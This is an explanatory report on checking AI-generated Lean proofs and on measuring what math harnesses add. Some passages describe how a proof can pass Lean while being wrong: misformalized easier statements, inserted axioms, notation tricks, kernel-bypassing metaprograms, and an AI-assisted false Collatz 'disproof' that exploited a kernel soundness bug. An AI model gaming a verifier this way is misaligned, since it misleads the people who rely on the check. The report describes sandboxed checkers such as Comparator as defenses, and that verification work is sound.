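When a model retries until a check passes, a check that is too strict is usually safer than one that is too lenient, but only if another correct attempt could pass. A program that requires the wrong exact answer will reject every correct attempt, however many are allowed. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used their verifiers in such a loop. They also removed tasks with known faults in the official checks before measuring agreement. Most of the answers they judged were artificial, such as a reference solution with a line deleted, and real attempts by agents may be harder to judge.

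## When can an answer pass the check and still be wrong?

A wrong answer can get past Lean, even though Lean is stricter than a test suite or a model judge. The formal statement may not mean what its author intended, the code may get around the check, or Lean's kernel may have a bug. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, lists four questions to ask before believing that a computer has checked a theorem. The post responded to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of which came with Lean code.

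### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

The post gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It is equivalent to this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. Lean still compiles the definition because a statement only has to be well formed to compile.

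People would probably notice this particular error quickly. Nobody could prove the statement, and a model allowed to prove the negation would soon try setting the variables to zero. The harness would then report a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem, and people would look for the mistake.

An error that makes a statement easier to prove but leaves it true is harder to notice. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem excluded the zeros but accidentally added the condition that c is smaller than a. Then cⁿ is always smaller than aⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ can never equal cⁿ. A model could prove this version in a few lines, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

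Misformalizations are common even in carefully maintained collections. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 2,615 statements in Lean, mostly research problems, in which contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations. In most cases the original text was clear and the Lean version was wrong, with two kinds of translation error accounting for 83% of the corrections. In other cases the text left out a detail that mathematicians take for granted, or itself contained a mistake.

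The text of Erdős problem 978, for example, was incomplete. The problem is whether a polynomial of degree k has infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. People who tried to formalize it found that it needed extra conditions. One is that no such prime power divides every value, since otherwise the answer is trivially no. The published wording now includes these conditions.

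The word "density" causes similar trouble in Erdős problems 125 and 741. It refers to the share of whole numbers that belong to a set, but the share up to a given limit may keep changing as the limit rises. For example, one set consists of a block of numbers from n! to 2 × n! for every n, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. At the end of each block, at least half of the numbers so far belong to the set, but just before the next block, only about one in n do. This set has a positive upper density and a lower density of zero, so whether it has "positive density" depends on which density is meant. AlphaProof Nexus solved problem 125 for the lower density, but a lower density of zero does not settle whether the upper density is also zero.

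If a problem asks for a value, the answer can change what the statement means. Firsching and colleagues give the example of `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, where the model has to replace `sorry` with a number. The fraction 1 is correct. But if the model enters the natural number 0, Lean treats the equation as natural-number arithmetic, in which 1 / 2 rounds down to 0, so the equation also holds. DeepMind's collection therefore uses a special placeholder that forces Lean to settle the kind of number first.

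### Why do some statements take thousands of lines?

A Lean expert can usually check a short statement quickly if all its terms come from Mathlib, because experts have carefully reviewed the definitions there. When Mathlib lacks a definition, someone has to write it, along with everything it depends on. In November 2026, a proposed Lean formalization of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

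Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups has the same difficulty. According to this theorem, every finite simple group (a basic building block of finite symmetry) belongs to a known list. The statement relies on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, including those of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general family. The Xena Project post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and it describes the existence of a proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

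That evidence is stronger against some errors than others. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false, so no valid proof could exist. But if a faulty definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be easier to prove and Lean would still accept the proof, so only reading the definitions can rule out that error.

### Testing a statement before trusting it

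Proof search is a good way to find faulty statements. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove every statement in DeepMind's collection, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. A proof can also show that an error does no harm. The Lean version of Erdős problem 124 had an assumption that did not belong, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof also works for the intended problem.

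Test lemmas, which are simple facts that must be true if a definition is right, can catch errors earlier. Whoever writes the definition proves them in Lean. Test lemmas and other basic facts about definitions make up 24% of the statements in DeepMind's collection. The proofs that AlphaProof Nexus had to supply about each OEIS sequence's first few terms were tests of this kind.

A few terms can't identify a sequence, however. The terms 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 could be the powers of 2 or the largest number of regions that lines between n points on a circle can divide it into, where the next term is 31 instead of 32. Even if the sequence is defined correctly, the conjecture about it can be misstated, for example with a range that wrongly includes zero. In the mailing-list discussion that Adamczewski started, the OEIS user Antti Karttunen found that a supposed disproof about sequence A379240 was false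 because two other sequences had been mixed up in the formal version.

Human review remains the main protection, and it is practical for small collections. An automatic pipeline formalized 18 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Bloom checked each of the 18 against the original problem.

### Does OpenAI's Lean code state the right theorems?

For about 38 of the 290 results in OpenAI's release, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers and never claimed that it stated their main theorems. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which the Xena Project post calls an impressive achievement, but it does not prove the conjecture.

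The other 250 or so results are not all confirmed either. As of November 2026, nobody had systematically checked them against the four questions, although the post's author saw no reason to expect failures. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers from the release because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, which fits the idea that results with Lean code are more likely to be correct, but three papers are too few to show it.

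Smaller projects also overstate what their code proves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, from a website written by instances of a language model, applies the same four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Lean's kernel accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files prove.

### Does the code compile?

Someone other than the code's author needs to run Lean on it and confirm that it finishes without errors. This is usually easy, but Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the post author's computer ran out of memory. The post's author declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

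Compiling unknown Lean code is also a security risk, because a file can run commands during compilation, including ones that delete data. The author therefore used a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do.

A valid proof may stop compiling when Lean changes. Two of the 26 files on the Artificial Wasteland site failed under Lean 4.36.0, and the instructions for one of them did not name the version it needed. Both files compiled again after repairs that did not change any statement. A compile failure is therefore a reason to check which version the proof was written for before concluding that it is wrong.

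### Does the code prove exactly that statement?

A file can compile without proving what it appears to prove. Lean accepts both of these lines:

```
axiom shortcut : False
theorem bad : 1 + 1 = 15 := shortcut.elim
```

The first line assumes a contradiction as an axiom, `shortcut`, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The Lean Language Reference recommends checking for this with `#print axioms`, which also exposes a hidden `sorry`. For an ordinary proof, the command lists at most three standard axioms, but here it would list `shortcut`.

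Some proofs use an extra axiom for a more legitimate reason, to speed up a long calculation. Lean can run compiled code and add the result as an axiom, which can be much faster than having the kernel work through every step. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler and on any library code that replaces a definition with a faster program. If the program and the definition disagree, someone can use the difference to prove a false statement. Moalla and colleagues excluded this method from the results of another harness, AxProverBase, which removed 35 accepted proofs across nine runs. The kernel had not checked the calculations in those proofs, though the theorems may all be true.

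Deliberate cheating allows more ways to pass the check with a wrong answer. A file can change Lean's notation so that a familiar-looking statement means something else. It can also contain a metaprogram (code that runs while Lean compiles the file) that adds a theorem without having the kernel check it.

SafeVerify and Comparator are independent programs that guard against such tricks. Both compare the submission with a trusted copy of the problem that has the statement and definitions but `sorry` in place of the proof.

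| What could go wrong | How the checker guards against it |
|---|---|
| The file proves an easier statement | It requires the statement and definitions to match the trusted copy exactly |
| The proof has a gap or an extra axiom | It allows only the standard axioms |
| A theorem bypasses the kernel | It runs the submitted proofs through the kernel again |
| The code tampers with Lean while compiling | The code compiles in a sandbox, and the final check happens outside it |
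| One kernel has a bug | Comparator can also run several independent kernels |

In OEIS Open, Adamczewski used three isolated containers with no network access. The model works in one, a clean copy of Lean compiles its proof in another, and SafeVerify accepts or rejects it in the third. Only the Lean source of the proof leaves the model's container, so if the model corrupted its own copy of Lean, that would not affect the check.

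Adamczewski ran Comparator on all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions, and it nearly always agreed with SafeVerify. Comparator rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran into its own resource limits. These differences lowered the score from 147 to 144. Neither program can compare a Lean statement with an English one, so neither score shows that the formal statements mean what the OEIS contributors intended.

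After Comparator accepts a proof, the user must still trust Lean's logic, Comparator's code, and the sandbox, and that no bug affects every kernel in use. The user must also trust the copy of the problem, because Comparator doesn't check whether the statement is right.

### Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with help from AI, and it contained no `sorry`. According to the August report *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean accepted it only because it exploited a bug in the kernel. This was the more serious of the two July bugs, the one that could get a false proof past Comparator.

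The mistake concerned the definition of new types. A Lean type can take another type as a parameter, as "list" takes "number" in "list of numbers". If a new type was nested inside one that never used its parameter, the kernel's simplified version of the definition left the parameter out, so the kernel never checked it. A programmer could use something meaningless as the parameter, derive a contradiction from it, and then prove anything.

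Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and issued new releases. The fix makes the kernel check the parameter.

The false disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but it had an unrelated one that its developer had just fixed, and the disproof exploited both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

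The postmortem and the release notes mention no genuine result that depended on the bug. Someone writing a proof in good faith was unlikely to trigger it, because Lean's usual front end would have rejected the meaningless parameter. Exploiting the bug required a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

More bugs have turned up since. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 12 kernel changes in the August release, including a fix for one other bug that could affect Comparator's verdicts. A later note in the same reference describes a false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted. Running more kernels helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Another independent checker, lean4lean, had the July bug too because its developers had adapted that part of the code from the official kernel.

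Comparator's strictest setting now uses the official kernel and four others. According to Artificial Wasteland, one of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction. This should make an exploit much harder, although other parts of the system could still have bugs.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announces a bet on whether an AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year. The proof must pass Comparator, and experienced Lean users must take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. Either a kernel bug or a subtly wrong statement would count. A wrong statement seems more likely, since DeepMind's collection alone has needed 291 corrections, while the known kernel exploits are few and quickly fixed.

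### What happens when thousands of proofs arrive at once?

Left to Solve is a website that invites people to point their AI agents at a list of 45,232 open problems. By December 2026, news coverage reported that 2,616 of them had been solved. Richard DeMillo, a critic of formal verification, disputes this figure in Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a post noting that thousands of the machine-checked submissions need further review and that many have already been classified as answering the wrong question. He does not say how many, so the true number of solved problems is unclear.

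A low error rate in the statements can produce a high error rate among the solutions, because faulty statements are often easier to settle. Suppose 3% of the statements are faulty, and models settle half of those but only 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 problems, they would settle 15 faulty ones and about 19 correct ones, so 44% of the accepted solutions would answer the wrong question. A random sample of all the statements would show an error rate of only about 3%, so reviewers need to sample the accepted solutions instead.

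Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a coordinated, large-scale effort to formalize mathematics, but they warn against haste because a badly run effort is likely to do lasting damage. The worry is plausible, since later theorems in a library build on earlier definitions, and a faulty definition can affect every theorem that depends on it.

### What is left for the expert to check?

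In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman argues that mathematicians come to understand a claim by trying to refute it, and that a certificate is a poor substitute. This is a fair point about understanding but a weaker objection to the reliability of the result, because an expert who doubts a Lean proof no longer has to check every step. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods, describes the remaining human job as checking that the formal statement is the theorem people meant.

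Until recently, formalization took too much work for this exchange to be worthwhile. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of 40 hours of human work per textbook page and assumes that a research paper takes 20 times as long per page. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken 132,800 hours to formalize. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even the textbook rate would give 6,640 hours.

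Lean saves a reader the most work when the proof is long and the statement is short and uses only Mathlib's definitions. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader can check the one-line statement, including whether it excludes zero, and leave the 13 million lines of proof to Lean.

Reading the Lean statement instead of the proof saves little work when the statement needs thousands of lines of new definitions, or when somebody has to work out what an ambiguous question meant. It also saves little when the proof is short. If a calculator can confirm that a conjecture fails for a particular number, reading the Lean statement may take longer than checking the counterexample. The reader of a difficult statement also has to know both Lean and the subject, which few people do.

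The classification of finite simple groups falls between these extremes. Reading 5,600 lines of definitions is far less work than refereeing a proof thousands of pages long, but it is still a lot of work for a specialist. The proof was public before anyone was known to have read the definitions.

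## How should the gain from a harness be measured?

The gain from a harness is the difference between a model's performance with it and the same model's performance without it on the same budget. Few published results allow this difference to be calculated. Announcements of solved problems usually leave out the failures, and many experiments give the harness far more compute than the model alone.

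### What announcements leave out

The mathematician Terence Tao makes a broader version of this complaint in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. He notes that most of the public evidence about AI in research mathematics does not come from controlled experiments. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what those attempts cost, how much people guided the work, or how much of a solution was already in the literature. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically runs different models on the same questions.

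Unreported failures distort the reported cost as well as the success rate. If a harness tries 1,000 open problems at $100 each and solves ten, it spends $10,000 per solution. An announcement that covered only the ten successes could still truthfully say that each took $100 to solve.

Contamination can make a literature search look like a discovery. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls ten Erdős problems that OpenAI announced as solved in October 2025. Solutions had already been published, but few people knew of them because the problems were so obscure.

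OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026 addresses some of these criticisms. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. About 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it tried. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. Without the full list of problems behind each figure, nobody can tell whether the model did worse or the problems were harder.

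The release gives less detail about human help and cost. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them makes the cost per result about 11 times higher.

### FrontierMath Erdős: one list, one harness, one budget

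FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom released in September 2026, addresses most of these criticisms by fixing the conditions in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems then open on his website, selecting those for which he thought a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He admits the choice is personal, and seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different).

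Each model gets one attempt per conjecture and no human guidance. The attempt ends when the model proves the conjecture or its negation in Lean, or when it has used $300 or 72 hours of working time. Comparator checks the proof. The published harness supplies a command line, algebra software and an offline library of papers, and it lets the model use subagents, a memory and a to-do list. These extras made no measurable difference in OEIS Open, but Adamczewski and Bloom kept them in case future models use them better.

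Because the problems were open in August 2026, no model trained before then could have memorized a full solution. A model can still succeed by combining known techniques, which is also how mathematicians solve many problems.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Anthropic, solved none. Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. Its other 66 attempts produced no proof within the budget that counted.

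By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's list. That total includes official runs, Epoch's unofficial attempts and outside work, such as OpenAI's October release, so it isn't a score for any single model.

These scores compare five models in one harness. They don't measure what the harness adds, because every run used it. But this protocol would work for comparing harnesses if the same model ran in each one.

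Such a comparison would still measure skill at Lean as well as mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, a question in geometry, took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The difference arose mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite. From the limited data that companies release, Binder estimates that solving an open problem costs $110 on average and formalizing a solution costs $940, although the two averages come from different problems. A model could therefore find the right argument and still reach a $300 limit before formalizing it.

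Even the number of problems solved depends on what counts as a problem. The nine Erdős results from Tsoukalas and colleagues are nine Lean statements, which Adamczewski and Bloom trace to seven numbered problems. They regard four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, one depended on the meaning of "density", the agent settled only two of the three parts of another, and it proved a variant of the last.

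### A mistake in the meter

Epoch's harness also let Astra exceed its budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that stopped at a nominal $300 had spent $545 to $572.

Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts and accepted only solutions that cost at most $300 at real prices. This removed one success, a disproof of problem 1 that cost $405. The failures needed no correction, since an attempt that failed with more money would also have failed with less.

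The correction can't undo the effect of the harness's budget display on how Astra worked. The display shows the model how much money remains, and when Astra had actually spent $300, it still showed about $140 left. With an accurate display, Astra might have hurried and either finished problem 1 within budget or failed one of the other two. Adamczewski and Bloom disclose all this, and the score of 2 seems fair.

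### Solving once and solving every time

Epoch also ran Astra on the same problems many more times, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness. Astra resolved five conjectures at least once across all attempts, which together cost more than $220,000. The official run had cost about $20,000, so the three additional conjectures took roughly $200,000 of further attempts.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
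|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

This model has solved five tasks at least once and two every time, so "solved five" and "solved two" are both accurate. Those two are also the only ones it solved for under $300, so a second official run would probably have produced the same score.

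The repeats also strengthen the case that Astra is better than the other four models. Two successes against none could easily be luck. But after its official success on problem 74, Astra solved it again in all five further attempts, each for less than $300, while each of the other models had failed on it with that budget. If all five models had the same chance of solving that problem, results this one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation is approximate because the harness changed between attempts.

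These counts are enough to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Problem 1 has two successes in four attempts. Of the six possible pairs of attempts, one contains both failures, one contains both successes, and four contain one of each. So pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%, and pass^2 is 1/6, or 17%. For problems 548 and 571, each with one success in three attempts, pass@2 is 67% and pass^2 is zero.

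Estimating pass@k by putting the observed success rate, c successes in n attempts, into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives answers that are too low on average. If the true success rate is 50%, at least one of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time, but the formula averages only 69% when applied to batches of four attempts. The fraction of pairs in each batch that contain at least one success is an unbiased estimate. It averages exactly 75% because every pair is itself a fair sample of two attempts.

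An unbiased estimate based on a few attempts can still be far from the true success rate. A model that solves a problem half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of solving it in all of four attempts. One success in three attempts is about as likely from a model with a 10% success rate as from one with a 70% rate. Both estimates also assume that all the attempts ran under the same conditions and that nobody used the results to decide when to stop. Epoch's extra attempts varied in budget, set-up and number, so the percentages given earlier for Astra illustrate the method more than they measure its performance.

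An evaluation with few attempts per problem can also miss problems that the model can solve. Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never resolved, Epoch tried 56 two to five times each, about three on average. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all three attempts about half the time.

Counting successes also obscures differences in quality, because each correct proof earns the same single mark. Problem 126 concerns the primes that divide at least one of the sums formed by adding pairs from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Turán had proved that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, and Erdős wanted a proof that it grows faster. Adamczewski and Bloom found on a first inspection that Astra's four proofs contain three distinct arguments. One shows growth at least like n^(1/8), another at least like n^(1/3), and the third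 at least like the square root of n, a far stronger result.

### How 128 attempts can mislead

Papers often compare many one-shot attempts with one long run of a harness. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of one-shot attempts, at $0.10 each, and a harness with a long loop solves it on 80% of its runs. With 128 attempts, the model alone has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once, so the harness appears to add 8 percentage points. Whether that is a real gain depends on how the cost of a harness run compares with the $12.80 spent on the 128 attempts.

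| Cost of one loop | One-shot attempts for the same money | Plain model succeeds | Harness succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 20 | 18% | 80% |
| $12.80 | 128 | 72% | 80% |
| $50 | 500 | 99% | 80% |

If the loop costs $2, the comparison with 128 attempts shows only a small part of a very large gain. If it costs $50, the harness is worse than asking the model again, but the same comparison makes it look better.

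LEAP's Putnam comparison does not match the token budgets of the plain model and the harness. The plain model produced no valid proof in 1,536 one-shot attempts, 128 on each of 12 problems. The harness solved all 12, but a single run could use 10 million tokens on one problem. Since the plain model never succeeded, a somewhat larger budget would probably not have changed the conclusion. Matching budgets matters more when the plain model already does well.

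In the third round of First Proof, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as its base model, solved nine. First Proof (2026) puts the total cost at $36 for Astra, with a single query per problem, and $1,888 for ProofCouncil. Astra therefore cost about $5 per solved problem, while each of the two additional problems ProofCouncil solved cost over $900.

The same money would have bought about 52 plain attempts at every problem, but it isn't obvious how to score them. If the proofs were written in Lean, one accepted proof among the 52 would be enough. First Proof's answers are in ordinary language, so something has to pick which one to submit, and counting any correct proof among the 52 would assume the plain model had a perfect judge. A fair baseline for ProofCouncil would split the $1,888 between plain attempts and a simple model judge.

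ProofCouncil also improved the citations, which the count of solved problems doesn't measure. Referees found them adequate in seven of its ten solutions, compared with four of ten for Astra alone. A mathematician who intends to publish might pay for better citations.

Dollars are usually the best unit for matching, because they account for long and short attempts, cheap and expensive models, and the judges and planners inside a harness. But dollar figures change when prices do, as Epoch found, so a report should include token counts and the date of the prices. Better still, it can plot the share of problems solved against money spent, as OEIS Open does, so that readers can compare two harnesses at their own budget.

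### Taking a harness apart

A matched budget shows whether a harness helps but not which part of it does. To find out, an experimenter can keep the model, problems, verifier and output limit fixed, and add one part at a time:

| Set-up | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | Starting point |
| Fresh attempts until the money runs out | Retries |
| The same, with tools such as code and library search | Tools |
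| The same, with the checker's messages in the next prompt | Feedback |
| The same, with splitting, shared memory or several agents | Structure |

Every row after the first should have the same budget. Otherwise each new part also adds more attempts, and its measured gain includes the effect of spending more.

The measured gain from each part of a harness depends on the order in which the parts are added. In Tan's experiments with verified programs, splitting a proof further did not help until the harness also handled repairs well, so an experimenter who added splitting first would have dismissed it. Removing one part at a time from the complete harness gives a useful second measurement. If a part adds a lot when it is added last but little when it is added first, it depends on the others.

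Each set-up also needs several runs, because small differences between harnesses can easily arise by chance. Suppose two harnesses each try the same 100 problems once and get the same result on 90 of them. Of the other ten, the first harness solves eight and the second solves two. The first leads by six points, but if the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 11% of the time. Repeat runs must cover the whole set, because rerunning only the ten disputed problems would introduce bias by selecting problems for their unusual results.

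### Wrong answer keys

All of this assumes that the verifier is right. The original FrontierMath, an Epoch project that predates the Erdős version, shows how wrong that assumption can be for benchmarks with answer keys. It contains several hundred very hard problems written by mathematicians. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to early research level, and Tier 4 is the hardest. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the harness compares the result with a key.

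Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known rate of uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338.

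Such errors can count against a model that made no mistake. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the printed statement of one public problem contained an error, and that several models had correctly solved the problem as printed.

Bad answer keys also shrink the measured gain from a harness. In the worst case, the keys to all the faulty problems, which make up 42% of the total, mark a correct answer wrong. A harness that truly raised accuracy from 50% to 70% would then appear to raise it from 29% to 41%, a gain of 12 points instead of 20. The highest possible score would be 58%, so a strong harness could seem to have stopped helping when it had already solved every problem that has a correct key.

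After the corrections, Tier 4 leaves little room to measure gains of any kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on it and calls the benchmark saturated.

### Verifiers for problems without an answer

FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch benchmark, has no answer key because nobody knows the answers. Each problem requires an object that is hard to find but that a program can test, and each has its own verifier. Some verifiers only check a whole-number solution to an equation, while others need specialist software. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a verifier may accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. For example, if a model's algorithm quickly factors certain enormous numbers, the model has almost certainly found something new, even though a few successes don't prove that the algorithm always works.

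Epoch tests the verifiers on variants of the problems that have known solutions, but this doesn't catch every flaw. In July 2026 it removed two problems because their verifiers were not good enough at recognizing correct solutions, according to Adamczewski and Bloom.

Epoch AI very roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so nobody knows what a perfect score would be. A program that checks whether an object has the right properties can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch doesn't publish percentages for this benchmark, and it retires each problem once someone solves it.

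FrontierMath Erdős avoids this difficulty by accepting a proof of the negation, although a conjecture that can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms would still be impossible to solve. However, it adds the burden of writing Lean. Epoch chose custom verifiers for the Open Problems partly to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to formalize. A harness could therefore produce a large gain on one benchmark and none on the other without either result being wrong.

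### Answers cut off by the output limit

A model can also score zero because it reaches its token limit before finishing an answer. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, tested three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on 150 competition problems from MATH and 150 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. They switched off the models' extended reasoning and limited each answer to 2,048 tokens.

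| Models and test | Limit | Cut off before a final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH | 2,048 tokens | 49 of 450 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 2,048 tokens | 5 of 300 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 8,192 tokens | 0 of 300 |
| Both, ARC-Challenge | 2,048 tokens | 0 of 750 |

Ordinary scoring marks cut-off answers as wrong, the same as completed answers that contain a mistake. For the Qwen models on MATH, cut-off answers made up 11% of all answers and nearly two-thirds of those the automatic scorer did not mark correct.

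A harness that sent those 49 answers back with a request to check them would give the models another chance to finish them. Accuracy could rise by up to 11 points even if the models found no mistakes, and the experimenter might wrongly attribute the gain to self-correction. For DeepSeek, the possible gain is less than two points. Five of its answers were cut off at the lower limit, and at the higher limit three of these were correct and two were wrong.

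Some real harnesses include a step of this kind. In Huang and Yang's harness for the Mathematical Olympiad, the second step mainly gave Gemini more time to finish its first draft. FrontierMath's harness instead allows a million tokens per problem but forces the model to submit an answer after 660,000, so that fewer attempts end without an answer to score.

The choice of scorer made an even larger difference in the same experiment. A rule-based program that compared answers with the key scored Qwen at 82.9% on MATH and DeepSeek at 75.0%. Yang and Hou suspected that the program had rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, so they had three model judges review the suspicious cases. When they accepted only unanimous verdicts, DeepSeek came out 6.9 points ahead of Qwen.

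The reversal doesn't prove that DeepSeek is better. At the 2,048-token limit, the judges reviewed 70 of DeepSeek's 75 rejected responses but only 24 of Qwen's 77, mostly because 49 of Qwen's had no final answer to review. DeepSeek therefore had more chances to gain marks. The judges agreed with the known verdict on all 100 control responses, but no human checked their decisions on the disputed responses.

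Rescoring only the harness's failures, and not the plain model's, would create an apparent gain in the same way. Both sets of failures need the same rescoring, and a report should give the number of unfinished, wrong and unreadable answers for each system before the accuracy.

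## Does ordinary use understate what models can do?

Ordinary use can understate a model's ability by a wide margin when a formal checker exists, and by much less when nobody can tell whether an answer is right. A typical user gets one quick, unchecked answer. A record result may come from a stronger model that worked for hours, used tools, tried many times and had a program confirm the answer. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between its best and everyday performance.

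### What makes up the gap?

The gap has at least six parts. Each row below comes from an experiment that changed mainly one of them.

| Part | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games, from low to maximum effort | 17.5% to 62.7% |
| Access to tools | Leanstral-1.5 on formalization, from no tools to Lean tools | 3.0% to 12.6% |
| Use of the tools | Two Claude models given false tool results, from optional to compulsory checking | 81% to 100% |
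| Number of attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro on easier Olympiad proofs in Lean, from 1 to 128 | 4.6% to 20.0% |
| External check | Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH with 10,000 answers per problem, from the best practical way of choosing to a perfect one | 41% to 98% |
| Total budget | GPT-6 Astra on 68 Erdős conjectures, from about $20,000 to over $220,000 | 2 solved to 5 |

These gains can't be added together, because they come from different models and tests and because they overlap. The first row uses ARC Prize's standard harness, where extra effort added 45 points to Astra's score. In the harness that preserved the model's reasoning between moves, Astra scored at least 98% at both effort levels, and extra effort added less than one point.

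Users can also change some parts much more easily than others. They can choose a reasoning mode with a click, but a perfect check may be impossible to get.

### What do most people use?

Default settings affect how much people use reasoning models. OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router, software that automatically sent some questions to a slower reasoning model, so users didn't have to learn when to choose it themselves. According to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported by The Decoder, the router raised the use of reasoning models shortly after launch from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan.

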